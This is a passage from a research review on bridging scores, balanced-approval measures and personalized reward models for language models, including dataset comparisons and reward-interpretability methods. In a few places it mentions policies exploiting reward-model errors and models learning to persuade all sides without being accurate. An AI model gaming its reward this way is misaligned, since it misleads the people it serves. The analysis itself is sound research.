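The divisive notes would still fail the current rule under a model with two axes, because their bridging scores are low in both versions. The two-axis model would show why the scores are low, and X would then have to decide whether to change the rule. Requiring agreement across both axes would be stricter than today's rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more lenient. X would again be choosing which groups are relevant, a choice the one-axis model makes automatically by using the largest disagreement in the data.

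### Language models that write for both sides

The most direct way to apply this to language models is to use the bridging score as a reward, which Li, De and colleagues propose under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of rater would judge a new note, and the system would compute the expected $i_n$ from those predictions and train the language model to raise it. The researchers warn that a model trained this way could end up writing in a bland, inoffensive style, or learn to write notes that persuade all sides without being accurate. To counter blandness, they suggest also rewarding novelty.

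X now runs a system close to this. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated writer that uses CN Grok, a language model with extra training on Community Notes data. The training draws on what people previously found helpful, which isn't necessarily the bridging score. People still do all the rating, but a second customised model predicts whether X's algorithm will classify a draft as helpful, and the system discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.

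In June 2026 this writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings. These results are impressive for the whole system, but they don't isolate the effect of training, because Miller and colleagues compare the full system with other writers rather than CN Grok with the ordinary Grok model. The system also uses the ordinary model, selects posts that are likely to need a note, and deletes notes that start badly. On its largest feed, it submitted a note for only 12% of the posts with a draft.

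A writer may not need special training to win broad approval. Li and Bakker built one from prompts and search tools and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When they recomputed the bridging scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, its notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. A writer can therefore raise its bridging score while hardly improving its ratings from one side, so developers should report each side's ratings as well as the score.

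Human feedback can also improve a text without any training. On X, a language model drafts "collaborative notes" and revises them in response to raters' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revision generally raised the bridging score, especially when the suggestions challenged a note's main claim. But these notes reached helpful status less often than notes by people or AI writers alone, and a main reason was a lack of ratings. X treats each revision as a new note, and the 19,146 versions received an average of 11 ratings or suggestions each.

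### Asking each side about an answer

A developer can also define the opposing groups in advance and measure approval within each. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 disputed issues in American politics. Its 7,434 participants said where they stood on an issue and then whether they approved of an AI answer about it. The 1,600 answers included the default responses of five models, responses arguing for one side, and balanced responses with a short paragraph for each side.

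The study's target is "maximum equal approval". It first excludes any answer if another has higher approval on one side and at least equal approval on the other. From the rest, it chooses the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. This can differ from the worst-off rule, which chooses the answer with the highest minimum approval. If one answer scores 0.90 and 0.70 with the two sides and another scores 0.65 and 0.75, the worst-off rule selects the first answer, while the smallest gap selects the second. In the study's data, different versions of the rule gave similar results.

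Every issue had an answer that both sides rated highly. The balanced responses most often met the target, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. Participants' approval of these responses was less than 10% lower than their approval of responses that took their own side. People who disagree about abortion or gun control can therefore agree on what a good answer about these issues looks like. This is encouraging for the idea of a shared component, although the two sides share a standard for answers here, not a position on the issue.

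In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), Konya, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging to a much harder conflict. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders wrote statements and voted on one another's. The researchers selected statements using the Community Notes model and "max-min agreement", which ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. A language model then merged and reworded the selected statements, and experts reviewed the results. In a final vote, every statement had at least 84% support on each side. The participants were already committed to peace work, so this figure is weak evidence of support in the wider populations.

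Neither study trained a model on the votes. An early attempt to do so, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), asked people to rate how much they agreed with candidate consensus statements. It turned these ratings into 10,434 pairs of statements and trained a reward model to predict which statement in a pair was preferable. The reward model beat simple baselines, but a second round of data increased the number of pairs by more than half and improved accuracy by only about 1%.

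Replacing the raters with a language model is cheaper, but it changes what the training measures. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses an AI judge that places each answer on a five-point scale from left to right and rewards the midpoint most. Unhelpful answers get no reward, which discourages evasion. The trained model beat every frontier model tested on the paper's own measures of consistency, but those measures reflect a judge's ratings of balance rather than approval from people on both sides.

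Simulated participants have a similar weakness. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) used a language model to predict how 42 people would rate statements about abortion. Even when the model had each person's full written opinion, its predictions correlated only weakly with the real ratings.

### What chat data lacks

Measuring agreement directly requires many people to rate the same item, which chat datasets such as PRISM rarely offer. PRISM also doesn't record where its participants stand on political issues, so Stray and colleagues collected their own data, gathering about 19 people's views of each answer. That is enough to compare types of answer, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single answer.

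A reward model could get around the shortage by predicting both $i_n$ and $f_n$ from the text, so that ratings of one answer inform the predictions for similar answers. The bridging score of a new answer would then be a prediction, and a policy trained to raise it could learn to exploit the reward model's errors. People would still need to rate a sample of the policy's new answers to check that the predicted agreement was real.

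The other requirement is a viewpoint axis that captures the right disagreement. On X, the votes produce a political axis because the notes are mostly about disputed claims. In everyday chat data, the largest disagreement might be about answer length. A model that inferred its axis from that data would favor answers that please both people who like long answers and people who like short ones, and could easily miss a political or religious divide. Asking people for their positions, as Stray and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but someone then has to choose the issues and define the sides.

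## Do the personal components predict anything real?

Researchers have found little sign that personal components predict real people's choices between chat answers better than a good shared reward does. The same components work well on simulated users with strong, consistent tastes. Real people may differ less than simulated ones, or the available data may be too limited to show how they differ.

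### PRISM and Community Alignment

Much of the evidence about real people comes from two datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people around the world to talk to 21 language models. Each person was asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers per turn. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so PRISM contains almost no evidence about who likes long answers.

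Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected more data per person for the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Annotators picked the best of four answers to either a fixed prompt or one of their own. The paper also reports a survey of 15,000 people, which is separate from the dataset.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
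| Countries | 75 | 5 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| People who judged the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

A "comparison" in this table is one choice among all the answers shown, so a choice among four answers can supply three training pairs.

### Switching the personal terms off

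Reward Basis Decomposition gives each user a population reward plus a personal departure from it, which makes the personal part easy to test. Eldagla and colleagues fitted it to the English-language choices of 200 Community Alignment users, with a median of 225 pairs per user. They kept an existing reward model frozen and used its internal representation of each answer. On pairs kept out of training, the existing model picked the answer the user preferred 64.0% of the time. Reward Basis Decomposition did 3.0 points better, with a spread of 0.4 points between runs.

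Setting every personal term to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a spread of 0.19, so the whole gain came from the population reward. On both datasets, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to another user.

Removing the penalty that might have shrunk the personal terms to nothing didn't help, though that training run probably stopped short of its optimum. Looking only at the 37 users with at least 250 pairs didn't help either.

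Personal terms did not help with new users either. Eldagla and colleagues trained the shared parts on 140 users, froze them, and fitted only a personal term for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from the new user | Population reward alone (%) | With a personal term (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
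| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The personal term probably fitted noise when there were few pairs. But the population reward beat the original reward model by 2.9 points on these 60 people, even though it was not trained on their choices.

### Could the method have found real tastes?

A null result means little if the method never finds anything. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested it on preferences they had planted themselves.

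One control used 60 invented users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. Each user judged about 240 pairs of answers from a shared pool, close to the amount in the real data. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, while users' own directions predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction predicted their choices 40 points better than another user's direction did. For real people, the difference was roughly zero.

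The other control used PRISM's real answers, but the researchers split the users into two groups and altered the answers' embeddings so that the groups had opposite preferences along one chosen direction. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. PRISM's small amount of data per person is therefore enough to reveal some kinds of individual preference.

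Both controls are easier than the real problem, however. The invented users never contradicted themselves, and the researchers left out pairs that a user would have found nearly equal. The invented tastes were also directions in the embedding that the method searches, so testing with them can't show whether the embedding represents what real people care about. The embedding comes from a reward model that gives a response the same score for every user, and Barreto and colleagues found that pooled training can remove the properties on which raters disagree.

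The preference planted in PRISM was also very strong. Along the chosen direction, the gap between two answers was half as long as the typical gap between their entire embeddings. That one direction accounts for about 20% of the squared length of a typical gap, whereas a random direction out of 4,096 would account for about 0.02% on average. Eldagla and colleagues also tried a signal eight times stronger, but nothing weaker, so the control doesn't show how weak a preference the method can detect.

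They accept that real preferences may be weaker or encoded differently. For example, one fixed direction per user can't capture tastes that change with the topic. The results are good evidence against strong tastes that hold across all topics and show up clearly in this embedding, but much weaker evidence against individual taste in general.

### Winning by punctuation

LoRe's published results had looked far better, and Eldagla and colleagues traced the difference to a formatting error. LoRe's released code passed the chosen answer to the reward model as ordinary text but passed the rejected answer as a Python list, with brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could identify the chosen answer by the punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The held-out pairs had the same error, so testing on them didn't expose it.

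When both answers were formatted the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as that of the reward model LoRe started from. Eldagla and colleagues add that private correspondence with Bose and colleagues supports this explanation.

The error also corrupted the shared part of the model, where it appeared as a universal preference for answers without brackets. Every basis reward converged on the direction that encoded the punctuation, because this direction predicted everyone's choices almost perfectly.

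On Community Alignment, the corrected LoRe scored about 3 points lower than the original reward model. It correctly predicted 99.5% of its training pairs but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had mostly memorised the training data. With a single basis reward, which leaves little room for memorising, it nearly matched the original model.

### From better scores to better answers

Predicting choices is only useful to a user if it leads to better answers. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested this link for LoRe, PReF and several other methods. They used reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model's weights alone and lets the reward influence each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes. Among the likeliest next tokens $v$, the system picks the one with the highest value of

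$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $r_u$ is user $u$'s reward, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the reward steers the text.

Rezk and colleagues found that on PRISM, a single reward for everyone predicted 64.5% of new users' choices, while personalized rewards predicted between 49.1% and 62.7%. This agrees with the null result from Reward Basis Decomposition, even though Rezk and colleagues used a different and much smaller model. They also note that LoRe's released code doesn't reproduce its PRISM results.

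Personalization did better on a set of Reddit summaries in which users had a simple two-way difference in style. The ten training users supplied about 2,100 preferences each, roughly a hundred times as many as a typical PRISM participant. LoRe predicted 82.6% of choices, compared with 73.7% for the single reward. When LoRe steered the language model, the combined score ranked the preferred summary higher 81% of the time, up from 62–65% without steering.

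For most other methods, the reward's accuracy carried over less well to the model it steered. Across methods, the rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.08 to 0.31 on the summaries, where 1 would mean that both put the methods in the same order.

Rezk and colleagues then asked the model to write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured how much each title overlapped with the author's real one. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

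| Method | Reward accuracy (%) | Overlap with the real title (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 45.5 |
| Single reward for everyone | 85.0 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 45.8 |
| User's past examples in the prompt, picked at random | – | 47.4 |
| User's past examples in the prompt, picked for similarity | – | 48.9 |

LoRe and the single reward differed by 19 points in reward accuracy, but the titles they produced were equally good. PReF's reward was only slightly more accurate than chance, and its titles were almost as good as theirs.

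Putting eight of the user's past examples in the prompt, with no reward model, worked best. This approach, called in-context learning, also did best with a 3-billion-parameter model, though not with smaller ones. Rezk and colleagues recommend it over the published reward methods, which is reasonable practical advice, but it is less clear that the gain comes from learning the user's preferences. Past titles also show the model what an academic title looks like, and in the earlier comparison of adapters, about 99% of the improvement on this kind of task needed no personal data. Showing the model another author's titles would have separated the effect of personal preferences from that of seeing academic titles in general.

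In the title experiment, a variant of LoRe was also used to evaluate its own output. It scored the steered titles higher than the unsteered ones 96% of the time, but steering had lowered their average overlap with the real titles from 45.5 to 41.1, with large differences between runs. A reward model is unreliable for evaluating text it has steered, because the steering may have exploited the model's errors.

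These results don't show that personal rewards fail in every use. A reward trained on complete answers may be bad at guiding a model one token at a time. Rezk and colleagues also didn't train a separate policy for each user, which they consider too resource-intensive at scale.

### How much room there is

A personal component can improve predictions only where people's preferences differ and each person chooses consistently. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the scope for improvement the "room for personalization". Its lower limit is the accuracy of a single reward for everyone, and its upper limit depends on how consistent each person is. If a single reward predicts 67% of choices and people pick the answer they favour 80% of the time, a perfect personal model can add only 13 percentage points. Measuring the upper limit requires repeated judgments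 from the same person, which preference datasets rarely include.

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets with very different amounts of disagreement.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Benefit of personalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Simulated people with opposed tastes | 100% | 98% | Largest |
| Personal-LLM | Eight reward models acting as people | 87% | 16% | Clear |
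| TL;DR | Five human raters of summaries | 49% | 27% | Small |

Accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods where users disagreed strongly. On TL;DR, the only one of the three datasets with human raters, nearly all the methods did about equally well. The majority's choice matched each rater's choice 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to personalize.

Average accuracy can hide a benefit to a few people. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled reward did not capture this user's preferences, but a separate reward model did. The near-zero average effect in Community Alignment could also hide a benefit from a personal term for a few unusual users, although Eldagla and colleagues' results show no sign of such a group.

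Personalization can also make a reward model worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged both well and fine-tuned a separate copy for each user. Scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% after training on the two simulated datasets and hardly changed after training on TL;DR. The P-SOUPS users differed over expertise, informativeness and style, and none of them had asked for less safety. The most likely explanation is that training on their preferences overwrote what the model had already learned. Keeping the shared reward frozen might prevent this, but Dong and colleagues tested only separately fine-tuned models.

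### Personal preferences or just better answers?

Some tests of personalization can be passed without any information about the person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, each for a different user's question. A language model wrote one answer in each pair to satisfy that user's criteria and the other to avoid them. The criteria came from an existing dataset of personal questions.

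The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, picked the intended answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Ma and colleagues present this as a failure of personalization, since accuracy is nearly perfect when a model receives the user's actual criteria. But Gemini reached 76% with no information about the user, so much of what the benchmark counts as personal must be what a good judge would expect most people to want.

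Human ratings support the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues say that the two answers differ only in how well they fit the user, but raters gave the intended answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6. An answer that deliberately avoids what the user wants to know is usually less helpful.

Reward models fine-tuned for personalization scored between 49% and 68%, mostly worse than ordinary ones. The comparison is a little unfair to them because the benchmark has only one question per user, and the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several.

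Giving the models the user's past questions in raw form lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions and the current one into a list of likely criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without any history. So past questions may well contain useful personal information, but some of the gain could come from working out what anyone asking the current question would want.

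Ma and colleagues also argue that their benchmark predicts which reward models produce better answers in use. It predicted this better than two earlier benchmarks, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37 across six models, and correlations of that size often arise by chance with so few models.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had language models infer facts about users from real conversations, then use the relevant facts to personalize answers. Human judges rated 54.6% of the personalized answers no better than generic ones. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings, and some rewarded answers merely for mentioning a fact about the user ("Given your interest in machine learning...").

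Many of the inferred facts were wrong. One model concluded that a user was learning French because they had once asked for a translation. Fitting a user-specific weight to a careless click is the same kind of mistake. The human judges also thought that only about 20% of the inferred facts should affect a given answer, while the language models picked 40% to 60%. But the judges weren't the users, so they could have missed personalization that the users would have appreciated.

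### The case for personal components

Defenders of personal components can blame the data rather than the idea. Suppose a user prefers formal answers 60% of the time, 10 points above an even split. With 19 choices between a formal and a casual answer, the standard error is about 11 points, which is too large to detect that preference. With 67 choices, it is about 6 points, and the preference would still be hard to establish. Real datasets provide even less evidence, because most choices don't contrast a formal answer with a casual one.

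The answers may also be too similar for people's choices to reveal their preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others would want a secular one, but if every answer offered is secular, their choices can't show this difference.

They found that this happens often. In their survey, people in all five countries varied widely in whether they preferred answers with traditional or secular values, and in how much they valued security compared with self-expression. In English, nearly all of the 21 language models they tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average.

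Their remedy is to have one model write all four answers together and to instruct it to represent diverse values. This raised the figure for traditional values from 15% to 60%. The researchers then tested whether such answers make preferences easier to learn. They paired PRISM's prompts with new sets of answers, had an AI judge choose among them according to a given value, and fine-tuned models on the choices. Models tuned on the diverse answers beat the originals roughly 70% to 90% of the time, while those tuned on ordinary answers did so about half the time, which is no better than chance. Because the same judge made the training choices and scored the results, the experiment shows that models can learn a value from more varied answers, but it doesn't show that any particular person holds that value.

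This explanation is convincing for PRISM, which used ordinary sampling. It is less convincing for Community Alignment, where the first choice in each conversation included three answers produced with this remedy. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personalization there either. Learning individual taste may require more varied answers, but they evidently weren't enough for this method and these 200 users.

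The best positive evidence from real users comes from PReF. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers and had each compare 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. The other 15 pairs compared GPT-4o's default answer with a version tailored to those weights. Volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The result is more impressive because they didn't know the test had two halves, and because the basis rewards came entirely from simulated users.

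PReF did even better with simulated users. On PRISM's prompts, its answers beat non-personalized ones 77% of the time after a user had made five choices, and 80% after ten. Answers based on the instructions that PRISM's participants had written for an AI won only 62% of the time. But the simulated users were language models, which are probably more consistent than people.

The trial with volunteers, by contrast, used real preferences but compared PReF only with GPT-4o's default answers. If most volunteers liked shorter answers, for example, PReF could have learned this from each of them separately and beaten the default without capturing any difference between them. A single set of weights fitted to all 28 people might have done just as well. Giving some volunteers answers tailored to someone else would have shown how much of the 67% win rate depended on differences between people.

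## How can one find out what the shared component contains?

The personal terms of Reward Basis Decomposition added nothing measurable for real users, so whatever the method learned about people is in its population direction, $V\bar{w}$. That direction is a list of 4,096 unlabeled numbers. Researchers have several tools for interpreting such a list, most of them developed for ordinary reward models.

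The tools carry over because an ordinary reward model also scores embeddings with a single vector, called the head:

$$r(x,y) = w_r^\top e(x,y) + b$$

The population direction simply takes the place of $w_r$.

### Comparing the direction with named concepts

To find out whether a reward direction favours confident answers, a researcher has a language model write pairs of answers that differ in confidence and in as little else as possible. Subtracting the average embedding of the unconfident answers from that of the confident ones gives a concept direction $c$. Its alignment with a reward direction $m$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

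$$\cos(c,m) = \frac{c^\top m}{\|c\|\,\|m\|}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random directions have a cosine within 0.03 of zero with any given direction.

Eldagla and colleagues measured eleven concepts against the population direction for Community Alignment and against the pretrained head of the Skywork reward model that supplied their embeddings. The last column shows the first measurement repeated after removing the part of the population direction that points along the pretrained head.

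| Concept | Population direction | Pretrained head | Population direction without the head part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.252 | 0.070 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.494 | 0.051 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | −0.042 | 0.063 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.408 | 0.048 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.362 | 0.043 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.394 | −0.030 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.457 | 0.023 |
| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.401 | −0.020 |
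| Safety | 0.030 | 0.424 | 0.018 |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.444 | 0.017 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.383 | −0.011 |

The first seven alignments are stronger than chance would explain, but all are weak, and the largest accounts for only 0.6% of the direction's squared length. The eleven concepts also overlap so much that they amount to about 3.5 independent directions, so the seven results aren't seven separate findings. Safety and "values", the concepts a developer would most hope to find in a shared core, align no more strongly than chance would explain. Picking the answer with more words predicts only 51% of people's choices, so length doesn't explain them either.

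*reward-lens* also includes a causal test, which adds some of a concept direction to the network's internal state and records how the reward changes. For the same Skywork model, the reward rose in a straight line for all six concepts. But every slope was 2.8 to 2.9 times the concept's cosine, so the test probably just measures the alignment again. Near the end of the network, the reward is linear by construction. Confidence and hedging, which are close to opposites, had almost the same positive alignment (0.26 and 0.25), so the contrasting texts probably differed in something besides the quality they were meant to isolate.

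### Listing features with a sparse autoencoder

Comparison with named concepts can find only what somebody thought to name. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list. It is a small network that rebuilds a model's embeddings from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few of them at a time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it as

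$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the embedding, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, and $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The remaining entries give the strength of each active feature, and the columns $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2$, sometimes with a penalty for using many features. The TopK version keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

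Putting the reconstruction into the reward formula gives

$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(m^\top d_i) + \text{constant}$$

so $m^\top d_i$ is the amount that one unit of feature $i$ adds to the reward. Sorting the features by this number lists what the direction rewards most. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents. *SAFER* (2025) does this for safety by finding the features whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected answers, then having GPT-4o rate how relevant each one is.

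Eldagla and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 features and compared the top 50 features of the population direction with those of the pretrained head. The two lists had one feature in common on PRISM and two on Community Alignment, so the directions differ greatly, but the overlap doesn't show what either one rewards.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained large autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in those weights. The autoencoders had just 30% of their features in common, and across the paper's experiments the TopK type depended more on the starting weights than an older type did. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller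 group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features still covered much the same region of the embedding space each time. A developer should therefore name only features that reappear across several runs.

### Scoring single words

A researcher can also examine the scores the vector produces rather than the vector itself. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Each model built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 answers, and each model built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

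A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while a Llama-based one from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave higher scores to "freedom". Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced this difference to the underlying language models. They then trained reward models from both language models on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off, although it became small with about 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models trained with the method behind MiCRo's backbone still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Some of what a reward model applies to all users therefore comes from pretraining text rather than from agreement among raters.

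Word scores can also reveal bias against a group in the shared part. Internet users ranked "Black people" about 200th on a website that covers more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. The reward models ranked the same phrase 6,591st on average. Christian, Kirk and colleagues suggest that training against harmful text may have taught the models to avoid the phrase altogether. They also found that common words tend to score higher than rare ones, so a fair comparison needs words of similar frequency.

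Eldagla and colleagues cite word scoring as a fallback for cases where concept alignment is inconclusive, and their own result fits that description fairly well. Trying it on the population direction would take little compute. Scoring Llama 3's vocabulary requires about 128,000 very short passes through the network, compared with about 113,000 longer ones for all the embeddings in their study.

### Removing what the pretrained head supplied

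The population direction could be the pretrained head in a slightly different form. To test this, let $b$ be the pretrained head scaled to length one, and subtract the part of $m$ that points along it:

$$m_{\text{rest}} = m - (m^\top b)\,b$$

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between population direction and head | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.63 | 0.75 |
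| Accuracy of the head (%) | 59.0 | 63.6 |
| Accuracy of the population direction (%) | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| Accuracy without the head part (%) | 62.9 | 66.3 |

The population direction is almost perpendicular to the head and predicts people's choices better. (These accuracies come from a single split of the data. Averaged over several runs, the lead on Community Alignment was 3 points rather than 7.)

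Eldagla and colleagues' conclusion that the gain doesn't come from the head holds for PRISM, where removing the head part of the direction changed very little. But on Community Alignment, removing it eliminated 4.2 of the 6.9 points gained, although it made up only 0.3% of the direction's squared length.

A direction perpendicular to the head can also produce scores that correlate with the head's. On PRISM, the correlation was 0.55 for $m_{\text{rest}}$. A developer can remove the head's influence on the scores by subtracting the multiple of the head that brings this correlation to zero, much as ArmoRM's developers did with verbosity.

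Five concepts' alignment still differs from chance after the overlap with the head is removed, and each concept keeps at least 79% of its original cosine. The paper is therefore too pessimistic about the concepts when it attributes most of their alignment to that small overlap.

### How different directions can give the same scores

A cosine treats all 4,096 dimensions alike, but answers differ much more along some dimensions than along others. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embedding differences between answers, the correlation between the score gaps from two directions is

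$$\text{corr}(m_A,m_B) = \frac{m_A^\top \Sigma\, m_B}{\sqrt{(m_A^\top\Sigma\, m_A)(m_B^\top\Sigma\, m_B)}}$$

The correlation between two directions' scores equals their cosine only if answers vary equally, and independently, along every dimension. Suppose answers vary independently along two dimensions, with a standard deviation 3.3 times as large along the first as along the second. The directions (0.83, 0.56) and (0.83, −0.56) have a cosine of 0.37, but their scores have a correlation of 0.92 because the directions differ only in the second dimension, along which answers vary much less.

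Eldagla and colleagues got the same two figures, 0.37 and 0.92, when they split 941 Community Alignment users into random halves and fitted a population direction to each. The first half's direction predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the second half's own direction predicted 67.2%. So the population direction scores answers consistently, even though the numbers that make it up vary with the sample of users. The random start of training doesn't explain this variation, because ten runs on the same data ended with nearly identical directions (cosine 0.9999).

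This undermines the concept alignments, because they are cosines that depend on the unstable vector. Projecting real answers onto a concept direction and correlating the projections with the answers' rewards would be more reliable.

The concept directions are unstable too. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical prompts. The directions derived from each model's texts for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.67. They agreed well for creativity (0.95) and formatting (0.93), but the cosine for repetition was −0.25, even though both sets of texts correctly showed repetition. Whether a reward direction appears to favour or penalise repetition can therefore depend on which model wrote the texts. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because directions from two halves of one model's texts had an average cosine of about 0.95.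 An alignment of 0.05 could easily result from the choice of model, and diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance when the second model wrote the texts.

Methods that steer a language model by adding a direction to its internal state give a similar result. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that different prompt templates, used with the same data, gave directions that had similar average effects, even though the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

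Stable scores within one dataset don't guarantee stable scores elsewhere. On PRISM, the direction fitted to PRISM beat the pretrained head by about 4 points. On Community Alignment, it predicted only 59.8% of choices, almost 4 points below the head and 11 below the direction fitted to Community Alignment. The two datasets differ in their people, prompts and answers, and the test can't separate the effects of these differences. A "population direction" therefore reflects how one dataset's raters chose between that dataset's answers.

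### An audit of a claimed consensus

Comparing the random halves doesn't test whether users agree. If 60% of users like detailed answers and 40% dislike them, each half will have roughly the same mix, and both will produce a direction that rewards detail. An audit therefore has to deliberately look for disagreement. The steps below start with the one that takes the least work.

| Step | Result that would refute a claim of consensus |
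|---|---|
| 1. Remove the personal part | The shared part alone predicts choices little better than chance |
| 2. Swap personal parts between similar users | The swap costs nothing, although the users are known to disagree |
| 3. Refit the shared part on disjoint groups | The groups' versions rank the same answers differently |
| 4. Measure accuracy for each group | The shared part is right less than half the time for some group |
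| 5. Search for groups that nobody listed | Some users' choices keep going against the shared part in new comparisons |
| 6. Check the trained policy's answers | Members of some group mostly reject them |

**Removing the personal part.** If the shared part still predicts choices well on its own, that proves little. A shared part that predicts 67% of choices gets a third of them wrong, and those could come mostly from one group. The developer should also train a model that never had a personal part, because a model can come to depend on an input without gaining much from it. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that sorts news articles with the help of a user's past articles. Hiding those articles from the trained model lowered its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points, but with them it was only 2.3 points more accurate than a model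 trained without them.

**Swapping personal parts.** Swapping with a random user exaggerates how personal a model is, because the other user also reads about different topics. In the news test, a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, a similar user's by 3.6, and an artificial history with matching topics by 0.9. For people the model had not trained on, their own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, which could be chance. The developer should freeze the model before swapping. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, explains that a model trained on swapped users learns the swapped pairings. It also restricts swaps to users with similar levels of activity.

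If swapping people's personal parts doesn't make predictions less accurate, those parts haven't captured how people differ. Any real disagreement in the data has either been averaged into the shared part or lost as noise. Reward Basis Decomposition reported this result on both datasets. Community Alignment includes prompts that at least ten people judged, so a developer can use those prompts to check how much people really disagree.

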